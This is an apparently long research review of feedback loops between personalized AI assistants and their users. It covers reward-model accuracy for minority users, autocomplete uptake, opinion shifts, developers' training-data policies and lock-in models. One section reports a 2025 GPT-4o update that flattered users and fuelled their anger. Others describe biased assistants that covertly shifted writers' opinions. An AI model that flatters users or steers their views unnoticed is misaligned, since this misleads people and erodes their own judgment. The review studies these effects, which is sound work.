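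Researchers can measure error more directly in reward models, by checking how often a model correctly predicts which of two answers a user prefers. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) sorted users by how common their preferences were in the training data. On Personal-LLM, a benchmark that simulates users by combining existing reward models, accuracy rose strongly with how common a user's preferences were.

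A pooled model with no personalization predicted the majority's choices 88% of the time and the minority's 57%. Two personalized methods, VPL and GPO, did about as well for the majority but worse for the minority, with VPL scoring 50% and GPO 34%. A third, P-RLHF, reached 89% for the majority and 70% for the minority. On a second benchmark, which has majority and minority preference styles, the pooled model, VPL and GPO all scored between 77% and 79% for the majority but only 31% to 34% for the minority. P-RLHF scored 78% for the majority and 70% for the minority.

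Random guessing would score 50%, so a model's score of 31% is very unlikely to be due to random error. The model has probably learned what the majority wants and applied it to people who want the opposite. This result supports the first link more clearly than anything in the agent experiments, and it shows that a model built to personalize can still treat unusual users as typical ones.

The size of the gap between the minority and the majority depends heavily on the method. Zhao and colleagues designed a model to reduce this gap, but it still scored 75% for the minority and 91% for the majority on Personal-LLM.

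An earlier comparison by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), *When Personalization Meets Reality*, reached similar conclusions about which methods fail. They classed users as a minority if they agreed with the majority vote less than half the time. They judged that the pooled model, VPL and GPO failed these users, while a separate model for each user and the design that Zhao and colleagues call P-RLHF served them adequately. However, their version of Personal-LLM had 333,000 samples from only eight simulated users, which is more data per user than any assistant has about a new user.

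Simulated users may also disagree more than real people do. One of the eight simulated users agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. Dong and colleagues also selected five human raters from a dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. All five agreed with the majority vote at least 81% of the time, and none met the paper's definition of a minority user.

*P-GenRM* (2026) offers evidence from real people that points the other way. It tests a personalized reward model on PRISM, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues built on. The method groups users with similar preferences, and the groups contained 18 to 930 samples. Accuracy was 65.3% across all samples and 65.2% when every group counted equally, so small groups did about as well as large ones.

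This counter-evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small group isn't necessarily far from the average, and an unusual person might belong to a large group that describes them badly. If most preferences in PRISM are widely shared, a model could also reach 65% everywhere by predicting what people in general like. To test the first link, researchers would need to measure each person's distance from the average on one set of their ratings and the model's error on another.

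### Whether fitting a model to each person helps

Kirk and colleagues found only a marginal difference between a model fitted to individuals and one trained on everyone's pooled ratings. After seeing one answer from each of four models, participants picked the individually fitted model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the original, generic model 22.0%, and the one with a profile in its prompt 17.7%. If a population prior were serving people badly, the individually fitted model should have been noticeably better than the pooled one.

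After longer conversations, the individually fitted model scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. Participants did not clearly rank one model first more often than the other. They would hypothetically have paid about 10 cents a week more for the individually fitted model.

An average of 1.46 points could hide a large benefit for a few people. If 5% of participants had gained 20 points and everyone else about half a point, the average would be the same. To find out, Kirk and colleagues would need to break the results down by how unusual each participant's earlier ratings were. The original dataset also had only about 45 ratings per person, which may be too few to move each person's fit far from the shared pattern.

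Pooled training may also have adapted somewhat to individuals. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences often ask different questions, so a pooled model can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. A user whose requests reflect an unusual taste could therefore get a suitable answer without a profile, but someone with unusual preferences about an ordinary request, such as an email to a landlord, would benefit less.

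Fine-tuning also made both models write longer answers, flatter users more and behave more like a friend, changes that most people rewarded. Training on human ratings might therefore leave a user who wants short, blunt replies worse off. But when the researchers adjusted for length, the personalized model's advantage over the generic one held up better than the pooled model's, so fitting to individuals probably did more than make the answers longer.

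Putting the profile in the prompt worked less well than not personalizing, but this is weak evidence about current assistants. Kirk and colleagues used small open models for that condition and didn't optimize the prompts, and they attribute much of the gap to shorter answers.

### Profiles that replace one average with another

A profile can narrow the options an assistant offers without pushing them toward the population average. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* measured how many useful options an answer included by combining 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. For each request, the researchers pooled the options that models suggested across all profiles and marked which would be useful to each user.

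Adding a profile reduced the share of useful options that GPT-5.4 included from 87.4% to 34.2%. Retrieved memories alone reduced it to 66.4%. All 13 models included a smaller share when they received a profile, and the best of them included only 52.9%.

The evidence for the direction of the effect is better than the evidence for its size, which is uncertain. In a separate statistical analysis in the paper, the researchers estimate the effect of a profile at 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points if the scale runs from 0 to 1, and call it modest. That is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than 50 points. In ten sample cases published for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the personalized answers contained on average 71% as many options as the generic ones, and in one case the personalized answer contained more.

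The omitted options varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, which suggests that an assistant could also misjudge someone by treating them as typical of their group. If the user at 10 belongs to an age group whose average is 3, a model that relies on the profile might pull the user toward 3 instead of 0. The user's results would then differ from the general population's but look typical for people of that age. An operator who measured only the distance from the overall average would underestimate the error.

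Evidence from real accounts suggests that such group differences may be smaller in practice. For *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had 800 people in the US paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts in April and May 2025. Most differences between the answers given to men and women, or to Black and White users, weren't statistically significant. Artificial profiles produced much larger differences. The hidden-costs study also used explicit profiles, so it may overstate how much a deployed assistant's answers differ by group.

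On some topics, ChatGPT gave nearly everyone the same answer, even on their real accounts. Asked to recommend five cuisines, it included both Italian and Mexican for 378 of the 387 people who got an answer. Four people got Ethiopian, three got Chinese and one got Vietnamese. In a separate survey, 66% of people wanted personalization when asking what to make for dinner. Missing data may explain part of the similarity in ChatGPT's answers, since 40% of its users in the study had nothing stored in its memory, which left it little to go on except the population prior.

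Wang and colleagues didn't ask which cuisines each person preferred, so they can't say how many people the common answer didn't suit. They also found that recommendations on most other topics, including films, were more personalized than people wanted. But they measured personalization by how many recommendations fell outside the five most common ones. Chatbots vary their answers at random, so some of the personalization they measured may have nothing to do with the user.

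The dating app recommendations are more revealing, because some apps serve a specific group. ChatGPT recommended an app aimed at queer people to only 14 of 77 queer users. It also recommended Grindr, whose users are mainly queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. ChatGPT did make less common recommendations, but not to most of the people they would have suited.

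## Whether people take on what the assistant offers

If an assistant offers 5 to a user who wants 10, the loop continues only if the user moves toward the 5. This movement, called uptake (λ), could be shallow or deep. A person might give a different rating, write a different sentence, hold a different opinion afterwards, or come to like something else. Experiments support the first three, at least in the short term, but hardly any have tested whether people's tastes change. Most of the experiments used a generic or deliberately biased system, so they are better evidence about influence in general than about personalization.

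### Ratings that follow a displayed prediction

Many recommender systems show users a predicted rating before they give their own. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, found that such predictions pull users' ratings toward them. They also worried that opinions formed this way would be less useful for making recommendations to others.

Ten years later, Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments on this effect, which psychologists call anchoring. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and the displayed rating still influenced theirs even though the programme was fresh in their memory. The effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the displayed rating. This fits the assumption that a user moves a fixed fraction, λ,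 of the way toward the model. The effect also depended on how reliable viewers thought the system was, so someone who trusts an assistant may have a higher λ than someone who doesn't.

Displayed recommendations also change how much people are willing to pay for a product, according to ERIM's summary of later studies, *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*. That effect is harder to dismiss as careless use of a rating scale, but its size seems to vary a lot. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes an attempt to subtract anchoring from ratings after users had given them. The correction worked badly, most likely because anchoring differs so much between users and items, so a single λ for everyone could be wrong for most users.

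Newer data from the film site MovieLens show that people also know things about their own taste that the site's predictions miss. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses members' answers to a prompt about how they would rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. Members' guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with these later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions. The study didn't test anchoring, but if members had simply copied the site's predictions, their guesses would have matched those predictions much more closely.

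Members may have been sticking to what they had already told the site. To check, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years earlier and later reported as unseen. The guesses correlated at 0.67 with those old ratings, which came first and so couldn't have been influenced by the guesses. But recommendations can still sway people who know their own taste. In a field experiment on the same site by Aridor and colleagues, recommendations changed what people expected to like and, through that, what they watched.

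### Changing how people compare options

Developers of language models more often collect comparisons than ratings. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could change how people compare two options without changing what those people want. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a model on people's preferences. Participants watched a vehicle take two paths through a simple game and chose the better one. Each move took a point off the score, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50.

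People can sensibly compare the paths in at least two ways. They can add up the points each path collected, or they can judge how good the driver's decisions were, which can favour a path that has collected few points but is heading straight for the goal. The researchers tried to push people toward one rule or the other and compared their choices with those of a control group.

| What the researchers changed | Choices moved toward points collected | Choices moved toward quality of decisions |
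|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's score under the rule | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to apply the rule | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then tested them in a different game | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |
| Reworded the question in a game with random jumps | Not tested | No clear effect |

The first experiment had about 40 people per group and the others only nine or ten, so some of the null results may be due to small samples. In the different game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder rule had tired people out. The random game also included a question meant to make people judge the expected outcome of each path. It didn't clearly do so, but it unintentionally moved them toward judging the decisions.

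The researchers influenced people deliberately, to make their answers fit the assumptions of the algorithm that would learn from them. Everyone had learned the same scoring system beforehand, so what counted as a good outcome stayed fixed. The experiments therefore show that an interface can change the preferences people express without changing their underlying ones, but not that an ordinary assistant does so by accident. The first experiment comes closest to an ordinary product, because the researchers displayed a number beside each path without telling anyone to use it. A "recommended" label beside one of two chatbot answers might work similarly.

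People sometimes change their answers for other reasons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people overrode their own judgment because they believed their answers would train a system and wanted it to learn better norms. In a log, these changes could look like people accepting what the assistant offers or resisting it, depending on which way the answers moved.

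### Writing with suggestions switched on

Text written with autocomplete is a more natural test, because the writer can ignore every suggestion. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indian and 58 American participants to write four short pieces in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. For about half the participants, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words whenever they paused, and they could press Tab to accept. The model received the topic and the text so far, but no other information about the writer.

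Participants accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw. Even so, suggested text made up 53% of the average Indian participant's essay and 42% of the average American's.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how alike the essays were by converting each one to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then comparing the lists as vectors. A score of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Essays from the same country also became more alike, but by less.

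Indian participants who used suggestions wrote more like Americans who wrote alone, and this shift was larger than the corresponding one for American participants. An algorithm trained to tell the two nationalities apart was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. On the leave emails alone, which contain few references to food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time on the emails written with suggestions. Grammar corrections don't seem to explain the change, because they were about as common in both countries.

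The participants' stated favourites changed much less than their style. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Christmas was the favourite of 3 of the 24 Indian participants who wrote without suggestions and 5 of the 36 who had them, which is nearly the same proportion. Sushi was the favourite in three essays written with suggestions and in none written without them. Indian public figures made up 54% of choices without suggestions and 44% with them. In groups this size, these differences are too small to show that anyone's preferences changed.

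People did write about their favourites differently when they had suggestions. Essays on Diwali written without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Those written with suggestions more often described sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which are common to many festivals. A user might therefore keep an unusual favourite but describe it in an ordinary way. An operator who tracked only which festivals people named would miss this change.

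The Indian participants relied more on the model even though it suited them less, possibly because suggestions appeal more to people writing in a second language. They also edited its suggestions in slightly more of their tasks, and each accepted suggestion saved them less time. If unusual users in general have a higher λ, calculations that give everyone the same λ understate how far unusual users move. But nationality is only a rough stand-in for unusual taste, and the experiment did not test how participants wrote after the suggestions stopped.

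### Opinions after biased autocomplete

A suggestion might also change what the writer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. Independent judges found that these writers' posts leaned toward the assistant's side, and their answers to a later survey leaned the same way. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

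Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group got suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, a second read a list of the same arguments before writing, and a third wrote with no help. On a five-point scale, the group with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the group without help. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

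About 30% of the people who were shown suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. They aren't a random sample, but people who disagree with the assistant have an obvious reason to reject its suggestions, so this selection should have made the group look less influenced. An operator who measured uptake by counting Tab presses would record zero for these users.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People given biased suggestions shifted toward the suggested position, while the control group's opinions did not change, so regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards, made no difference.

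According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci considers three explanations possible. People may adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or have the assistant's arguments fresher in mind. The effect may fade within days if the arguments are only fresher in mind, but it might persist if people have concluded that the opinion is their own.

Nobody has shown which of these happens over the long term. In 2023, AIhub reported that the team was studying how long the shifts last, but the experiments published in 2026 measured only short-term effects. Dolan says it is unclear whether the shifts persist for weeks or months, or build up with repeated use. The earlier illustration in which taste drifts 10% toward behaviour each round is therefore a guess, and the real figure could be close to zero.

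An assistant can also shift its users' opinions without making them more alike. If everyone who uses it moves half a point toward supporting standardized tests, they differ from one another as much as before. They grow more alike only if people further from the assistant's position move further. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) offers some indirect evidence that this happens, because participants moved toward the model's bias whatever their party loyalties. That result also counts against the assumption in Dean and Morgenstern's model that people move away from what they dislike.

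The researchers built a bias into all of these assistants, so the experiments show more about the effects of a clearly biased assistant than about how biased current assistants are. An ordinary assistant that drafts a slightly bland email isn't trying to persuade anyone to write that way. Real models do have biases, however, and *IssueBench* (2025) finds that these are strikingly similar across models on most political issues. People who use different assistants could therefore be influenced in much the same direction.

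### Five days of advice from a personalized assistant

The experiments above tested a single session, and none personalized the assistant. The trial by Akbulut and colleagues used personalized assistants and lasted five days. At first, participants were less willing than the control group to follow a personalized assistant's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations when it had memory and 0.41 when it had a survey profile. One possible reason is the difference in instructions. Another is that an assistant that seems to know too much too soon feels presumptuous. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group. It rose faster with the survey profile, and by the last session that group's gap with the control group had shrunk by about half.

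Repeated exposure had clearer effects than personalization did. People in all three groups came to feel closer to the assistant, find it more useful, and be more accepting of getting advice, care and friendship from chatbots. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these changes might partly reflect taking the same survey repeatedly or spending a week thinking about relationships. A comparison group that wrote in a diary for 20 minutes a day instead would have helped separate these effects from those of using a chatbot.

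At the end, participants judged the assistant's suggestions for new uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Personalization did not change how many impossible ones they accepted. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average than the control group, but this result was exploratory. More surprisingly, after five days, people in the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those with a survey profile did not. This matters if it lasts, because friends and colleagues are among the influences that could keep a user's taste unusual.

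The trial didn't measure convergence toward a norm, so none of this shows that participants became more alike. Someone who followed excellent, individually tailored advice every day would score high on uptake without moving closer to the norm.

Akbulut and colleagues review other research on whether personalization increases influence, and the results are mixed. In a political persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to the person had a small effect compared with changing the model or its rhetorical strategy. But in an earlier study by Matz and colleagues, messages that ChatGPT matched to people's personalities were more persuasive than generic ones.

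If personalization does raise uptake, it could partly defeat its own purpose. Suppose an assistant with a personal weight of 0.5 has an uptake of 0.2. By the formula for where the loop settles, the user at 10 ends up at 8.9. If raising the personal weight to 0.7 makes the suggestions more suitable, and uptake rises to 0.5 as a result, the user ends up at 7.7, further from their own taste. There is a hint of this effect on uptake in the writing experiment, where people accepted 9.2% of suggestions in the first third of a task and 15.9% in the last third, perhaps because the suggestions improved as the model had more text to go on.

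### Refusing, editing and avoiding

People reject most of what autocomplete offers. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, 68.8% of rejected suggestions were on screen for less than half a second before the writer typed on. Many writers probably hadn't read them, so the rejections are weak evidence of deliberate resistance, but unread suggestions can't have much influence either. In the catalogue study by Matz and colleagues, the order of items had almost no effect on what people chose. The partisan YouTube viewers described earlier kept choosing partisan videos even though the site recommended more moderate ones.

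Editing is more active. Participants in the writing experiment changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in about six out of ten tasks. Sometimes editing restores what the writer wanted, as when the user rewrites a draft all the way back to 10. But *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that people can keep the assistant's framing even when they rework suggested text in their own voice. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from a set the assistant had already filtered. A person can judge every suggestion carefully and still never reach the idea they would have had alone.

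In *Human or machine?*, a study of editing translations, 93.3% of 60 participants said they check a text more carefully if they believe a machine wrote it. Such self-reports may be unreliable. In the autocomplete experiments, most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

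There is better evidence that people resist an AI's influence when they have something to check it against. A study by Landes and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues cite, found that few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified tissue samples with an AI that made systematic mistakes, then classified more without it. Warnings made them less likely to pick up the AI's bias, although similar warnings had failed with autocomplete. One explanation is that a tissue sample has a right answer, so a suspicious person can look again. Someone deciding how formal an email should be has only their own sense of what sounds right, and autocomplete's suggestion may already have changed it.

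Some writers go further and delete any phrase that sounds like a chatbot, so their uptake of those phrases is below zero. With λ at −0.1, the user at 10 who receives a draft at 5 writes at 10.5. If one group of writers avoids the assistant's style while another adopts it, average uptake could be zero even though the assistant affects nearly everyone. Avoidance may also be limited to wording, since a writer can cut the telltale phrases and keep the assistant's outline.

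### How large uptake might be

No study here estimates λ for a personalized assistant, but some of the results convert to a rough figure if we add assumptions.

The writing experiment gives two very different estimates of λ. If every writer moved the same fraction of the way toward one common style, the rise in similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 would imply a λ of about 0.06. This is probably too low, because the suggestions depended on what each person had typed and so didn't all pull toward the same style. The other estimate, the share of each essay that came from suggestions, is around half. This is probably too high, because a phrase like "finds you well" counts as suggested text even if the writer was about to type it.

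On a five-point opinion scale, the writer and the assistant can be at most 4 points apart, so a shift of nearly half a point is at least about an eighth of the gap. If people started at the midpoint and the assistant argued for the extreme, the gap was 2 points and the shift was about a quarter of it.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people made a judgment of fact, whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched their answer 32.7% of the time. Deferring makes sense if the other party might know better, which is less often true when the question is about your own taste.

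The last column of the table shows where the user at 10 would settle at a personal weight of 0.5.

| Basis for the figure | Rough uptake (λ) | Behaviour settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of essays | 0.06 | 9.7 |
| Opinion shift from a neutral start | 0.25 | 8.6 |
| Switched judgments about faces | 0.33 | 8.0 |
| Share of text from suggestions | 0.5 | 6.7 |

This range is too wide to treat as an estimate. At the low end, the assistant barely affects the user, and retraining on influenced behaviour adds about 0.01 units to the user's loss of distinctiveness. At the high end, the user loses a third of what made them unusual, and retraining accounts for 0.8 units of that loss. An operator can use the range to test how sensitive a forecast is, but shouldn't rely on a value from the middle.

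A product team can measure λ more easily than it can borrow a value from elsewhere. The team can randomly vary what the assistant offers and see how much the final result changes. For example, among users who would write emails with a formality of 10 on their own, some might get drafts with a formality of 4 and others drafts with a formality of 6. If the emails they send average 7.6 and 8.4, a difference of 2 in the drafts has produced a difference of 0.8 in the emails, so λ is 0.4. The team should calculate λ separately for unusual users, because in the writing experiment the people the model suited least relied on it most.

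## Whether changed behaviour returns to the model as training data

The user at 10 received a 5 from the assistant and wrote something at 7.5. That text can return to the assistant in two ways. On the fast path, the assistant stores it in the user's memory or profile and draws on it in the next conversation, which affects only that user. On the slow path, the developer uses ratings and conversations to train the next shared model. This can move the population prior, which changes what the assistant offers to people who have never used it.

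### The fast path

Since April 2025, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations as well as the details it has saved about them, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that, depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also use their files and connected apps such as Gmail, and that its newer memory system continually updates a summary of the user. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that Google, Meta and Microsoft also offered personalization that carried over between chats.

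In these products, the third and fourth links can form within days. Suppose a woman has connected her email account to an assistant, and she sends her landlord a complaint it drafted, which is more polite than the one she would have written. The next week, the assistant might find that email and treat it as a sample of how she writes. In describing memory, OpenAI doesn't say whether the system distinguishes sentences a user wrote alone from sentences the assistant suggested.

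An operator can test this path in an afternoon. A tester accepts several suggestions they would never have thought of, then opens a new chat to see whether the assistant repeats them unprompted. The tester also makes the same request from a fresh account to see how often the assistant would have made those suggestions anyway.

The fast path can produce all of the feedback in the earlier example where the user settled at 7.5 instead of 8. Average behaviour stayed at 0, so the extra half unit came entirely from the model relearning that user's influenced behaviour. But drift in one user's memory doesn't change anyone else's assistant.

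### The slow path

King and colleagues read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies don't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Anthropic changed its policy most recently. In autumn 2025 it switched from training on consumer chats only if the user opted in to training on them unless the user opts out.

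OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describe each company's current rules on using people's data for training.

| Developer | Consumer chats it may train on | What it may use if the user rates an answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All, unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | The whole conversation, even if the user has opted out |
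| Anthropic | Those of users who allow it, plus chats flagged for safety review | The whole conversation, which it stores for up to five years |
| Google | Those that take place while "Keep Activity" is on | The rating and up to 24 hours of chats, even if "Keep Activity" is off |

Activity saving was on by default for adults, according to a March 2025 notice from Google. All three companies exclude temporary or incognito chats from ordinary model training, but they may make an exception when a user rates an answer or triggers a safety review.

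OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business plans or its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) unless the customer opts in. So if a company builds an email assistant on the API, OpenAI doesn't train its models on the users' chats by default. The company still has to check whether it trains any system of its own on those chats.

Opting out doesn't fully prevent a user's changed behaviour from returning to the model as training data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public blogs and forums among the company's training sources, so a blog post that someone wrote with an assistant could still be used for training.

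Chat records improve on the click logs of recommender systems by keeping the assistant's answer next to the user's reply. Chaney and colleagues advised companies to keep this kind of record. But chat records omit what the user does outside the chat. If the user at 10 copies a draft at 5 into an email program and rewrites it there, the record contains only the draft at 5 and no complaint. A developer who counts such drafts as successes comes close to refitting the prior to the model's own outputs.

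Privacy protections may also make unusual users harder to recognize. Anthropic separates ratings from the user's ID and doesn't combine them with the person's other conversations. Google disconnects chats from accounts before outside reviewers assess the answers and suggest better ones. These are good practices, but a reviewer who sees one strange request can't tell that the user has wanted the same thing for years, and may suggest a more ordinary answer as an improvement.

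### What developers don't disclose

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can tell how much of their training data comes from users, because neither company gives proportions. OpenAI names three broad sources: the public internet, third-party partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It also says it increasingly uses synthetic data. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* gives a similar list.

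A California law that took effect in 2026 requires developers to summarize their training data. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's first disclosures don't identify any specific datasets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items, including whether they name their main sources of user data for training. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the items had changed. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

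The unknown proportion of influenced behaviour in the training data could make a large difference. Suppose tastes and noise both have a variance of 25, so the personal weight is 0.5, and users have an uptake of 0.5. After one round, users' behaviour has a variance of about 15.6. If all the data comes from this behaviour and the developer mistakes its variance for that of tastes, the next model's personal weight falls to 0.38. A newcomer at 10, whom no assistant has influenced, then gets 3.8 instead of 5. If influenced behaviour makes up only a tenth of the data and the rest reflects uninfluenced tastes, the same newcomer gets 4.9.

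### When users' ratings changed ChatGPT

Even a small amount of user data can have a large effect if the developer uses it to decide which answers to reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was trained using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

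OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial judged the model partly by thumbs ratings, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault that those ratings had probably helped to cause. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

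The episode is good evidence for part of the fourth link, because it shows that ordinary users' ratings can help change a model that millions of people share. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the loop. OpenAI doesn't report whether earlier versions of ChatGPT had influenced what those users liked. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, so how much the ratings contributed to the problem is unknown.

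The model also did not clearly pull people toward an average. An AI that flatters everyone by agreeing with them might make conversations sound alike while making each person surer of their own opinion. The risk for an unusual user is the indirect one in Tomašev and colleagues' model, where flattery hides how poorly the AI fits that user.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help reduce flattery, but it may not help someone who has spent a year getting used to ordinary drafts and is now satisfied with them.

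The case also gives a rough estimate of the slow path's speed. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each update counted as one round of feedback, the 27 rounds needed to halve a user's distance from the average in the earlier example of drifting taste would take a little over five years.

### A model of mutual trust

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, an International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study how beliefs, rather than tastes, change when a shared AI and its users learn from each other. They worry that people and the AI will keep confirming each other's mistakes until contrary evidence no longer changes anyone's mind, which they call lock-in.

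In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown number, such as the length of a river, each taking repeated, noisy measurements. In each round, the AI combines its own estimate with the people's and announces the result, and each person combines that announcement with their own measurements. They give more weight to estimates that come with more confidence, but may discount them.

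Qiu and colleagues use λ for both discounts. To avoid confusion with uptake, this section uses A for the AI's trust in each person and H for each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value, 0.1 means counting a tenth of it, and 0 means ignoring the estimate.

The problem is double counting. The AI's announcement already includes what each person told it earlier, but people treat the announcement as independent evidence and become more confident. When they report back, the AI counts their evidence again.

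To see when this gets out of hand, follow one unit of confidence. One person reports it, and the AI counts it as A units. The AI then announces its estimate to N − 1 people, each of whom counts A × H units. The total is now

(N − 1) × A × H

If this product is at most 1, new measurements eventually outweigh the echo and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo grows exponentially until new measurements have almost no effect, and the group soon becomes certain of a wrong number. When Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with the product at 0.9, the estimates converged toward the truth. At 1.1, they converged on a false value in every run.

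With 100 people, A and H only need to be slightly above 0.1 to cross this threshold. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, though they note that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. The condition also depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If the AI averages it instead, A is 1/(N − 1) and the product is H, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI at more than face value.

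The value the group locks onto may also be only slightly wrong. It depends mostly on early measurements, and if 100 people make independent errors, those errors largely cancel out.

The model suits facts better than preferences because it assumes one right answer for everyone. A user who wants emails at 10 is no more mistaken than one who wants them at 0. People in this model also grow alike below the threshold, since they all learn the truth. The threshold therefore separates accurate agreement from confident error, but it doesn't show when unusual tastes would disappear.

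### Whether personalization only makes the chambers smaller

Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization "merely shrinks the size" of the echo chamber, from one for all users to a small one for each, and that lock-in can happen with any number of agents. That is true in their model, but lock-in requires much more trust when there are fewer agents. For one person with a private AI, N is 2, so A × H must exceed 1. If both trust levels are 0.2, A × H is 0.04. For 100 people who share an AI, that product is multiplied by 100, giving 4, which is above the threshold.

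A private AI might, however, give far more weight to what its only user says than a shared AI gives to each of its many users. If it takes everything the user says at face value, lock-in occurs once the user takes what it says at more than face value. An assistant that knows someone well and sounds confident could plausibly earn that much trust.

Even then, people would become stubborn but stay different from one another, because each private loop would start from different measurements and lock onto a different value.

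Real personalized assistants are in between, since they keep separate memories but share an underlying model and a population prior. The claim about smaller chambers is a reasonable warning about entrenched beliefs, but it is little help in predicting whether users become more alike.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions instead of numbers. The language model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people, whose starting opinions came from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and an authority they regarded as an expert. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and announced a combined view, and the people revised their opinions according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

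On all four topics, opinions bunched together near 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not stepping down. Opinions on it started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was around 0.9. People had become more alike by moving away from the original average, so an operator who measured only distance from that average would have concluded that they were becoming more distinctive.

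The feedback may not have caused all of this. The same language model played everyone, and it may lean toward one side of these questions. An authority that announced a fixed opinion every round might have led people to the same views. Comparing the simulation with that case would show how much the feedback adds. The simulated people also received no new evidence from outside the loop, which Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include.

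### What people wrote after each update

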